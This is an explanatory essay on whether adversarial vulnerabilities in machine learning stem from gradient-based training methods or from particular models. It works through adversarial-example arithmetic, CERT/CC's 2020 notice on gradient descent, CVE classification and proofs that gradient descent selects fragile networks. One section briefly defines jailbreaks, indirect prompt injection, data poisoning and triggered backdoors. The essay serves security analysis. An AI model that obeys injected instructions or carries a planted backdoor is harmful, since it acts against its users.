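# Whether vulnerabilities in machine learning belong to training methods or to specific models

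## Trained models, training methods and what counts as a vulnerability

In machine learning, a training procedure derives a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. Modern spam filters, face locks and chatbots are made this way. Such programs have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can make a program name the wrong object in a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Other attackers write prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions, or plant material in the data a developer will use to train the next version. Research on these weaknesses predates current systems; *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a simple filter and leave it readable.

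Nearly all AI systems now in use are trained with gradient-based methods, and nearly all are open to these kinds of attack. The weakness could come from the training, but it could also come from the data, designs and tasks that the systems largely share. The cause matters most to whoever has to fix the weakness, because a company can withdraw or retrain one faulty model, but a fault in the method would come back every time anyone used it.

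### From examples to a trained model

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. An input goes in as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The function combines them with the parameters and gives out a result: a score for "spam", say, or a probability for each word that might come next in a sentence. Training sets the parameters, in four steps that a computer repeats many times over:

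1. It runs the model on some training examples with the parameters as they stand.
2. It measures the error, using a formula (the loss) that sums up in one number how far the results lie from the right ones.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that parameter grew a little.
4. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

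A model with a single parameter w is enough to show the arithmetic. It predicts w × x, and its one training example has x = 2 and the right answer 6. With w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as w grows. With a step size of 0.05, the update adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to w, which makes the prediction 3.6 and the error 5.76. A second update reduces the error to about 2.1, and further updates move w towards 3, where the error is zero.

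Practical versions of gradient descent differ mainly in how they turn the gradient into a step. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on one public index. Every model whose developer had disclosed the procedure for the main stage of training used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, which are all forms of gradient descent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, and Muon is its first serious rival; developers have adopted Muon for large models including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

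For a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a common error measure is log(1 + exp(−y × score)). It is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side and grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. Standard training calculates this error only on the training examples, not on inputs near them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that standard training therefore does not require a model to resist altered inputs, and that a developer who wants this resistance must build it into the training procedure.

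A training run produces a trained model, which is one particular set of parameters. The same method can produce any number of different models, because a run usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same network on handwritten digits five times, changing only the random numbers, and got five different models with nearly equal accuracy. Four misclassified 0.77% of the test digits, and one misclassified 0.83%.

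The training method is the learning algorithm, which consists of the error measure and the rule that updates the parameters. The training recipe is the method plus the data, the architecture (the form of the function), the stages of training and the settings. A deployed system is a trained model with the software, filters and permissions around it. Developers of large language models first train a base model on an immense collection of text, which is called pre-training, and then adapt it with further training, called fine-tuning. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so the company whose name is on a product may not have carried out the stage in which a flaw arose.

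### What makes a flaw a vulnerability

The most useful definition of a vulnerability for this subject comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between people who find security flaws and the companies that must fix them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* applies the term to conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Mistakes alone therefore do not make a model insecure. A security policy sets out who may do what, and it is often unwritten. For example, the owner of a phone expects that a stranger's face will not unlock it. CERT/CC lists design decisions, unforeseen interactions between systems and changes in the surroundings as causes of vulnerabilities, as well as programming errors.

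A flaw in a machine learning model can become a vulnerability when the model's surroundings change. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, give the example of stickers on stop signs. Image classifiers that a sticker could fool existed before self-driving cars, but there was no vulnerability involving stop signs because nothing on the road depended on the classifier's answer. The researchers compare this with buildings, which were not vulnerable to aircraft before aircraft existed.

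Suppose a student and a bank both download the same program for reading handwritten digits. The student uses it for coursework. The bank uses it to read the amounts on cheques written by customers, some of whom would like to alter them. Both copies have the same parameters and would make the same mistakes, but only the bank has a policy that an attacker can violate and a channel through which to violate it. The bank's policy may need careful wording, since a statistical program always makes some errors. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy could set an acceptable rate of false alarms and misses. An attacker who can keep supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare can push the program past that rate.

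The definition does not limit vulnerabilities to deployed systems. A training method could have one too, even though it guards nothing itself. Security practice already allows a flaw to belong to something more general than the machine under attack. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. An operating system may have a flaw that only certain configurations expose, so a server configured differently is safe even though the product is vulnerable. Similarly, a training method could have a flaw that does harm only in some of the places where people use its models. Evidence is needed to determine whether gradient-based training has such a flaw.

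### An adversarial example in numbers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, in some stated measure of size. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that very simple models also have adversarial examples, and that one line of multiplication is enough to explain them.

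Suppose a linear classifier labels black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels as "cat" or "dog". Its 10,000 inputs are the pixels' brightnesses, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. A score above zero means "cat" and a score below zero means "dog". One photograph of a cat scores 2, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), turns into an 88% probability of "cat".

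The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount (assuming no pixel is already too close to black or white). Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5, from 2 to −3. The probability of "cat" drops from 88% to about 5%.

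In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the budget per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore handle random camera noise well and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

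The calculation explains how the attack works but not where the flaw lies, which depends on the data. If the average cat picture and the average dog picture differ by only 0.04 at every pixel, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can turn one into the other exactly, and no classifier, however it was trained, could tell the altered cat from a real dog. The flaw is then in the task or in the size of the budget. But if every cat photograph also had a bright pixel in one corner, with brightness 0.9 where the dog photographs have 0.1, a classifier that put all its weight on that pixel and set its threshold at 0.5 would withstand any change of 0.05. A classifier that spread its weight evenly over all the pixels would still fail. Both classify the unaltered average pictures correctly, so accuracy on ordinary data does not distinguish them, and the training determines which one results. A training method's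 tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others is called its implicit bias, and much of the case against gradient descent depends on it.

Researchers assume small budgets partly for convenience. Spring and colleagues object that an attacker who can change a file at all can usually change it as much as they like, so a strict limit on the change is hard to justify in practice. But the limit makes the problem precise enough for mathematical proofs, and the proofs on both sides of the dispute depend on it.

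### The other attacks

Adversarial examples are attacks on a trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by whether the attacker acts during training or after deployment, and by the attacker's goal.

Two kinds of attack are specific to language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect prompt injection and say it is possible because untrusted text is joined to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

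Poisoning is tampering with the training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or cause errors on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The standard example of a trigger is a small square of white pixels in a photograph. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor.

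Some attacks extract information about the training data from a trained model. An attacker who finds the right prompts can get a language model to reproduce parts of that data, including private details. A milder attack reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the data.

An attacker who can only send questions to a model can also steal it, by using the answers to work out its architecture or parameters. Spring and colleagues report that, in special cases, this has recovered a model to the limits of numerical precision. The model may answer every question correctly during the attack, and the only policy the attacker violates is the owner's wish to keep the parameters secret.

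### Where a flaw may lie

Conventional security has long sorted flaws by how general they are. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels: one installation's configuration, a particular program, a protocol that many programs follow, and an algorithm that protocols rely on. Everything built on a flawed algorithm inherits the flaw, as happened with MD5, a once common way to compute digital fingerprints for files. The list has to be longer for machine learning, because data and training come between the algorithm and the product.

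| Place | What shares the flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Every model for that task, however made | The attacker may change a picture by more than the two classes differ |
| The data | Every model trained on them | A planted web page sits in text that several developers collect |
| The training method | Every model that the method yields | The error measure puts no price on mistakes just beside the training examples |
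| The rest of the recipe | Models with the same architecture, stages or settings | Designers choose nearly linear components because they train easily, and small changes to the input then add up |
| A base model and those derived from it | One model's descendants | A backdoor in a free, downloadable model survives in products that companies build from it |
| One trained model | A single set of parameters | Apple fixed a flaw in Face ID, its face lock, by improving the models behind it |
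| The deployed system | One product or installation | A programming error in TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, lets data overrun the memory reserved for them |

The boundary between method and recipe is partly a convention, and where people draw it can affect whether they attribute a vulnerability to the method. A developer who adds a penalty for mistakes on altered inputs but still uses gradient descent has changed the method if the error measure counts as part of it, but not if "method" means only the update rule.

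A defence can be in a different part of the system from the flaw. Security practitioners distinguish a fix, which removes the flaw, from a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or limits the harm. For example, a filter in front of a classifier may stop most altered pictures but leave the classifier just as fragile. A successful defence in one product is therefore weak evidence about where the flaw came from.

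### CVE identifiers and CWE entries

Flaws get their names from two public lists. One is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where each identifier is a unique code for one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The Face ID flaw, for instance, is CVE-2019-8760. The list's name includes both "vulnerabilities" and "exposures" because the CVE Program once called a problem a vulnerability if it would count as one under every reasonable security policy, and an exposure if it violated only some of those policies.

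The companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), catalogs types of weakness. One is "buffer overflow", in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, and thousands of individual flaws may be instances of it. Another entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that do not adequately handle adversarial changes to their inputs. Spring and colleagues observe that either an algorithm or a particular trained model could be an instance of this weakness.

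The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from deciding a case solely because the technology is artificial intelligence. They also require each record to name at least one affected product, and direct those organisations to give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Face ID and TensorFlow fit this scheme easily, but gradient descent has no supplier or version number. CERT/CC published a notice about gradient descent in 2020 under its own numbering, without a CVE identifier.

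## The 2020 notice on gradient descent, and how a flaw is assigned to a method

CERT/CC published its notice on gradient descent, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. The notice concerns a mathematical procedure, whereas most CERT/CC notices concern particular products, whose makers can then issue a fix. In it, Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright described "a vulnerability in the algorithm": an attacker who can influence what a gradient-trained model has to classify can force it to give any wrong answer the attacker wants.

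### The claim and the advice

The formal part of the notice covers only classification by neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers of simple calculations. A developer wants the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over all the inputs the network might receive. Finding them often takes too much computation, so the developer uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few randomly chosen examples, and accepts parameters θ̂ that are good enough. In the notice, CERT/CC claims that if the network with parameters θ̂ labels an input x as y, an attacker can find another input x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" but receives an arbitrarily different label y′.

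The attacks CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers, and attackers with more access generally needed less effort. In one, the attacker chose what text a speech recogniser would produce from an audio clip. In another, patterned spectacle frames made a face recogniser identify the wrong person. In March 2019, stickers on a closed road sent a Tesla into another lane.

CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended adversarial training (adding adversarial examples to the training data), testing against known attacks, and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. CERT/CC warned against processing the inputs before they reach the model and against hiding the gradient, because both defences fail once the attacker knows about them.

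The fields at the end of the notice are nearly empty. CERT/CC listed no vendors and notified none. The severity score is 0, and every input for calculating it is a dash.

### An arbitrarily small change

As written, the formal claim is either false or true of practically every classifier, depending on how one reads "arbitrary".

On one reading, an attacker can succeed from any input with any perturbation budget, however small. The cat-and-dog classifier is a counterexample. It is a single-layer network that gradient descent could have produced, and it gives a photograph of a cat a score of 2 from 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by at most ε, the score moves by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε. A budget below 0.02 cannot bring the score down to zero, so every picture within that distance of the photograph still counts as a cat.

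The same reasoning works for ordinary networks with many layers. Suppose the winning label leads by a margin m, and a change of size ε can reduce the lead by at most K × ε. Then no change smaller than m/K alters the label. This safe distance is greater than zero but may be too small to be useful. Researchers have trained some networks for which they can prove a useful safe distance.

On the other reading, the attacker needs only some input to start from, and one always exists. If someone gradually blends a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label changes at some point, and a picture just short of that point needs only a tiny change to get a different label. The same thing happens with a classifier that a programmer wrote by hand, so it cannot be a fault of gradient descent.

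A defensible claim has to state the task, the attacker's budget (how much the attacker may change each input) and the share of ordinary inputs on which the attack works. One such claim might be that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on a certain collection of photographs mislabel nine in ten of those photographs when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03. This counts against the method only if some other classifier can do the same task and withstand attacks within the same budget. Otherwise, the fault may be in the task.

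CERT/CC made no such comparison. The notice attributes the weakness to the approximate parameters θ̂, but the ideal parameters θ* might be just as weak, since they too would only minimise the average loss on ordinary inputs. The advice to use adversarial training also fits poorly with this diagnosis, because adversarial training itself uses gradient descent. If it worked completely, the fault would lie in the ordinary error measure, and the rule that updates the parameters would not need to change. The notice was a reasonable warning to practitioners, since in 2020 nobody had a reliable general defence against a determined attacker, but it does not show that gradient descent causes the weakness.

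### MD5 and floating-point arithmetic

Later that year three of the notice's authors, with April Galyardt, examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. CERT/CC is one of the organisations that can assign them, so it could give one to gradient descent. Spring and colleagues began with their four levels of flaw: configuration, implementation, protocol and algorithm.

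The level matters because it determines who can correct the fault. If an administrator leaves a system directory open for anyone to write to, the fault is in the configuration, and the administrator can correct it. If the source code contains a mistake, the maker has to issue a new version. A fault in a protocol such as Transport Layer Security, which encrypts web traffic, is present in every program that follows it, so the body that maintains the protocol has to change it. Protocol designers usually trust the cryptographic algorithms inside their protocols.

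MD5 is the precedent for giving an algorithm a CVE identifier. It is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. Researchers learned to produce such pairs, and by 2008 they could use them in practical attacks. The weakness has its own identifier, CVE-2004-2761, although many products used MD5.

Under the CVE rules of 2020, the number of identifiers depended on whether anyone could use the flawed protocol or algorithm securely. If a secure way existed, each product that failed to follow it got its own identifier, since each maker had its own mistake to correct. Otherwise, one identifier covered all the products.

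Spring and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, as an example of a method that can be used securely. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. A programmer who forgets this can create a vulnerability, and at least one such case has an identifier (CVE-2006-6499). But coding standards explain how to handle rounding errors, so the fault belongs to the program. The researchers knew of no equivalent guidance for gradient descent, because nobody had found a secure way to train a model with it. They concluded that, under the rule, gradient descent should get a single identifier, as with MD5.

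This argument is incomplete because the rule depended on whether a secure way to use the method existed, and the researchers could establish only that nobody knew of one in 2020. The student who runs a digit reader on coursework is also already using a gradient-trained model securely, since no attacker can reach it. If that counts as an option for secure use, gradient descent resembles floating-point arithmetic more than MD5.

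The comparison with MD5 has other limits. Every program that uses MD5 computes the same function, so two files with matching fingerprints match everywhere. Gradient descent produces a different function for each developer, and a picture that fools one network may not fool another. MD5 also had a specific security purpose, which a pair of matching files defeats. Nobody designed gradient descent to resist attackers, so the people who use models trained with it have to supply the security policy.

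### A score of ten and no owner

Vulnerabilities usually get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight questions about how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow in a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues tried this for the notice on gradient descent. They could imagine an attacker working over a network, automatically, without an account or any action by a user. The harm could extend beyond the model to whatever it controls. Their worst case was the Tesla, which might crash after being forced to change lanes. Even though they assumed that no confidential information leaked, the score was 10.0, the maximum.

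The researchers thought the score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was unsuitable. The notice's score of 0 is no more informative, because the scoring form was left blank. An algorithm by itself has no worst case to score. The 10.0 applies to a car in traffic, and the same calculation for the student's digit reader would be close to zero.

Ownership was a further difficulty. Under the 2020 rules, an issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. For MD5, the owner could be the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that published its specification. Stochastic gradient descent for neural networks dates from the late 1980s and has no such body. The nearest thing to a vendor would be the researchers who wrote the original papers, and Spring and colleagues thought them poorly suited to maintaining it. Spring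 and colleagues did not regard the lack of an owner as decisive, since abandoned software can have vulnerabilities too, but it leaves CERT/CC with nobody to notify or ask for a repair.

The researchers checked the notice against each rule and found that it qualified for a CVE identifier. Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, still thought a CWE entry might suit it better. They were uneasy about the lack of an owner and noted that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others. Many organisations, including US federal agencies, also require their staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, which in practice means those with a CVE identifier. Unlike a CWE entry, a CVE identifier for gradient descent would have obliged these organisations to fix something for which the only remedy was defence in depth.

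That last reason is a good one for an office that manages vulnerabilities, but it concerns the consequences of a label and doesn't help locate the flaw. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

### The printed T-shirt

In a second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier, nicknamed CVE-tee, for particular trained models. Xu and colleagues had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs that detect people in images. CVE-tee would apply to specific downloadable versions of the two detectors. Both versions came with parameters that their developers had trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs.

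A trained model fits the CVE system better than an algorithm does. It has a version, and it may stay in use for years. The YOLOv2 model, for example, had been available since 2016. It is harder to decide which models are similar enough to share an identifier for a flaw. The creators of Faster R-CNN, for instance, released it first in MATLAB and then in Python, and other people rebuilt it in several software libraries.

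There would also be many more identifiers, perhaps several hundred a year. For comparison, all software received about 20,000 in 2019. As far as the researchers knew, every trained model failed against an attacker who understood its defences, so every published model would have an unresolved vulnerability from its first day. Most of these vulnerabilities would score above 9. The researchers worried that people might stop sharing their models as a result.

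The two choices would give a defender different information. If the identifier belonged to gradient descent, a security team whose cameras use one of these detectors would first have to find out which of its products contained gradient-trained models. Makers rarely disclose this, and ordinary vulnerability scanners cannot detect it, but today the answer would be nearly every product with AI in it. The advice would then be general, such as changing the sensor, filtering the pictures, monitoring for suspicious patterns or limiting what the system does when the model is wrong.

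With CVE-tee, the team would look for particular model files and would know the threat was printed clothing. It could require everyone on site to wear a uniform and have guards enforce the rule. Or it could install infrared cameras, with a detector trained on infrared images, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

More specific identifiers therefore allow more specific advice, but neither of these measures shows what caused the flaw. The uniform leaves the detector unchanged, while the infrared system replaces the sensor, data and model all at once. The T-shirt's pattern fooled two detectors of different design, which suggests a cause beyond any one model. However, both detectors have the same task and training data, and both come from gradient-based training, so the case cannot separate these causes. Spring and colleagues left open whether an identifier for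 the data or for the model-building software might be more useful.

Apple's repair of Face ID doesn't show what caused the flaw either. The company gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the data, the architecture or the training method.

### Finding a cause by changing it

Nearly every model in use comes from gradient-based training, so its use in fragile models is weak evidence that it causes the fragility. The causal question is whether the fragility would remain if developers used another training method.

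A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle can't bring on a storm. To find out whether X causes Y, someone has to change X in a way that can affect Y only through X. Philosophers call such a change an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for one. The intervention alone must determine X, neither the intervention nor any cause of it may affect Y by another route, and all other causes of Y must stay as they were. A drug trial violates the condition about other routes if patients recover because they received a pill, whatever was in it.

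In an experiment on training, X is the learning method and Y is the share of inputs an attacker can make the model misclassify within a fixed budget. The experimenter might replace gradient descent with a random search that tries small changes to the parameters and keeps those that lower the error. If the random search works only on a small network, and the experimenter compares that network with a large one trained by gradient descent, the architecture differs as well as the method.

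Masked gradients, which give an attacker no useful signal, are a counterpart to the placebo. Many attacks use a model's gradient to decide how to alter an input. If the new method produces a model with masked gradients, these attacks will fail even though adversarial examples exist. Measured fragility then drops, while real fragility may be the same.

An intervention measures the difference between two outcomes in stated circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can fool gradient-trained networks on 90% of the pictures in one collection and networks from the random search on 40%, so the effect of the method is 50 percentage points. On another collection the figures might be 90% and 88%, an effect of only two points. The claim "gradient descent causes fragility" is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative, data, architecture and budget. Woodward (2009), in *Causation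 in Biology*, uses "stability" to mean whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. A flaw that belongs to a method in any strong sense should have a stable connection with it.

### Causes that are too narrow or too broad

The method and the particular parameters may both cause the same failure. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what matters and leave out what does not. Woodward explains the idea in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) with Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Naming scarlet as the cause is too narrow, because she would have pecked at any other red, while naming colour is too broad, because she would not have pecked at blue.

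If every network that gradient descent fits to certain data is fragile, then blaming the parameters of one network is too specific, because any other parameters the method produced would also have given a fragile network. Blaming machine learning in general is too broad if some other learning method produces robust networks.

Yablo considered the claim about scarlet false, while Woodward considers it incomplete. The philosophers Shapiro and Sober give a reason to prefer Woodward's view. If a function gives 6 for both 3 and 22, and someone enters 3, it would be odd to deny that the 3 produced the 6 just because 22 would have too. By the same reasoning, a vulnerability record that names one detector and another that names gradient descent could both be correct, though the narrower record would leave out the other models that need attention.

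A broader cause can be a worse explanation. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024), Ezra Rubenstein discusses the objection that a pigeon that pecks at a red target might also peck if someone fed it, tickled it or stimulated its brain. If we always preferred the more general cause, we would choose "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", which covers more cases but explains less. Blaming "any training that yields fragile models" would have the same defect. CWE-1039, the entry on adversarial changes, comes close to this because it names the failure without specifying the reason. That does no harm in a list of weaknesses, but it does not help anyone decide whether to replace gradient descent.

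The cause may also be a combination of factors. Researchers had argued over whether the patterns that networks respond to in adversarial examples were noise or real properties of the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some could be artefacts, regular patterns that arise when an instrument processes a signal in a particular way.

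One of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. Mathematicians can approximate a signal by adding smooth waves, but if the signal jumps, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number eliminates it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, although it gives the wrong height for the signal there. The waves and the jump together produce the overshoot, so neither is the whole cause.

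Buckner did not show that adversarial examples arise in this way. If some do, replacing the method would remove the flaw on some data and make no difference on other data. The artefact might also come from the recipe rather than from gradient descent. Buckner's example is a checkerboard pattern that early image generators left in their pictures. Researchers traced it to how the step size in one of the network's operations interacted with the data, and reduced it by using a different operation.

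Buckner proposed running many different learning methods on the same data. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact. But researchers who do not yet know which design choices produce which patterns cannot be sure they have varied the right ones.

### Three questions for the evidence

These ideas lead to three questions about any flaw in a trained model.

| Question | What a yes would establish | What a no would establish |
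|---|---|---|
| Does every model the method yields have the flaw? | Training again with the same method will not remove it. The task could still be the cause, if models made in other ways have the flaw too | The method does not make the flaw inevitable, though it may make it common |
| Does it go away when only the method changes? | The method is a cause, compared with that replacement and in those circumstances | The replacement has the flaw as well, so the data, the task or the architecture is a likelier cause, unless the two methods fail for separate reasons |
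| Can one model be repaired while the method stays the same? | The model's owner can act without waiting for a new method | The owner has to change the method, or the task or policy if no method would help |

MD5 fits the pattern of a flaw in a method, because every program that computes MD5 has the weakness and a developer can remove it only by replacing MD5 with a sound alternative. An ordinary programming error belongs to one product, because other products made in the same way don't have it and the maker can correct it alone. Gradient descent could be a mixed case. If most models trained with it were fragile and another method did better, but a careful developer could still use it to train a robust model, then gradient descent would contribute to the flaw without making it unavoidable.

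Two of the questions need careful wording. "Every model" has to mean every model that performs its task reasonably well. A useless network that labels every picture "cat" has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, since no change to the input alters its answer. A repair has to work against a kind of attack, not just one instance of it. The developers of a person detector could retrain it on photographs of people in the patterned T-shirt, but it might then fail on the next pattern someone printed. A filter in front of the detector would not count as a repair either, since it is only a mitigation.

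Each question needs different evidence. Replacing the method in a controlled experiment can show whether the method makes a difference. A successful repair shows that repair is possible, but failed attempts leave the question open. One robust model would refute the claim that every model is fragile, but no number of fragile models can prove it. CERT/CC supported its claim with examples. Establishing it for every network that gradient descent could produce would require a mathematical proof, with the data, architecture and perturbation budget stated in advance.

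## Proofs that gradient descent selects fragile networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for a narrow class of networks and data, a robust network exists, but an idealised form of gradient descent converges to a fragile one whenever it fits the training data. The proof relies on gradient descent's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach certain solutions among those that fit the data.

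### Where gradient descent ends up

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters classify every training example correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys research on which of these settings gradient methods reach. Most of that research tried to explain why trained networks usually do well on new data, even though most of the settings that fit the training data would not.

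The simplest case is a linear classifier with the logistic error measure, log(1 + exp(−y × score)). Once the classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every score and lowers the error further. The error never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their direction (the proportions between them) converges. Many directions classify the examples correctly, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the largest margin, the distance between the class boundary and the nearest training example.

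The proofs about fragility concern networks with two layers. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, its offset. If the result is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs 0. This rule is the ReLU, a common choice in real networks. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another weight and adds everything up:

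score(x) = Σ v_j × max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

Here w_j · x means multiplying the matching entries of w_j and x and adding the products. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score class −1. Doubling every parameter multiplies the score by four but leaves the label unchanged, so again only the direction of the parameters matters.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where that direction goes. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic error measure or a close relative, the exponential one. Once the error is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of its parameters converges to a stationary point of this problem:

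minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i × score(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

θ is the list of all the parameters, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The developer never asks the computer to solve this problem. The preference for small parameters is a by-product of following the gradient. A stationary point passes the standard first-order test for a minimum, much as level ground passes a test for the bottom of a valley. It may not be the minimum, and Vardi notes that it may not even be the lowest point in its own neighbourhood.

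### Small parameters and large distances

Among linear classifiers that give every input a score of at least 1, the one with the smallest weights is the most robust. This is because an input's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Vardi and colleagues use a simple example to show that this does not hold for networks.

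Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, each a list of 10,000 numbers. Each example has the value 100 in a different position and zeros everywhere else. Half the examples are labeled +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per example, both give every example a score exactly equal to its label.

In the first network, neuron j has the weights 2x_j/10,000 and an offset of −1. Its own example produces 2 − 1 = 1. Any other example produces 0 − 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Changing an input by a length of less than 50 can neither switch on a second neuron nor switch off the right one, so it can't alter the label.

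The second network has weights half as large and no offsets. Each neuron still produces 1 on its own example, but on all the others its sum is exactly 0, the point where it switches on. An attacker can take a positive example and add a little of every negative one. This switches on 5,000 negative neurons. Each lowers the score by 0.0004, so together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The change has a length of about 2.8.

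The squares of the parameters add up to 20,004 in the first network and 10,001 in the second. The second network, the fragile one, is therefore the better solution to the margin problem. The offsets that protect the first network from small changes make its parameters larger, and these offsets are not needed to classify the training examples.

### One change that fools every trained network

The general theorems require each input to have length √d, where d is its number of entries, and the examples to lie nearly at right angles to one another. The number of examples, m, can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of x_i · x_j for any two different examples.

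Under these conditions, there is a robust network built like the first one in the example. If x_i · x_j is never more than a fraction q of d, the network withstands any change up to (1 − q) × √d/4. It needs at least one neuron per training example.

The main theorem covers every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the margin problem, whatever its width. All of them fail against the same change:

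z = η × (sum of the positive examples − sum of the negative examples)

Subtracting z from any positive training example makes its score −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative one makes its score +1 or higher. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), where c is the smaller class's share of the examples.

The proof starts from a consequence of stationarity: each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. For a positive example, the argument then has four steps:

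1. The example's score is exactly 1, the lowest that the margin problem allows.
2. Subtracting z does not increase the output of any neuron that counts towards the positive class.
3. Subtracting z raises the weighted sum in the neurons that count towards the negative class. Some may be switched off at first, so the proof splits z into two parts. The first part is large enough to bring all of them to the point of switching on.
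4. The second part raises their combined contribution by at least 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1 or below.

The formula for z contains nothing about the network, so anyone with the training data could calculate its direction before training begins. The attack would work for any width and any starting parameters, provided that training fits the data, so retraining with a different random seed would not help. Within these limits, every model the method yields has the flaw, which answers the first question about a flaw's location.

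### The gap in numbers

Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 3,333 examples, all exactly at right angles to one another and split as evenly as possible. The theorem permits no more examples than this, since 10,001/3 is about 3,333.7. Each input has a length of 100, and any two inputs are about 141 apart.

The general formula guarantees that the robust network withstands changes of up to about 25. When the examples are exactly at right angles, the same construction withstands changes of up to 50, as in the earlier example.

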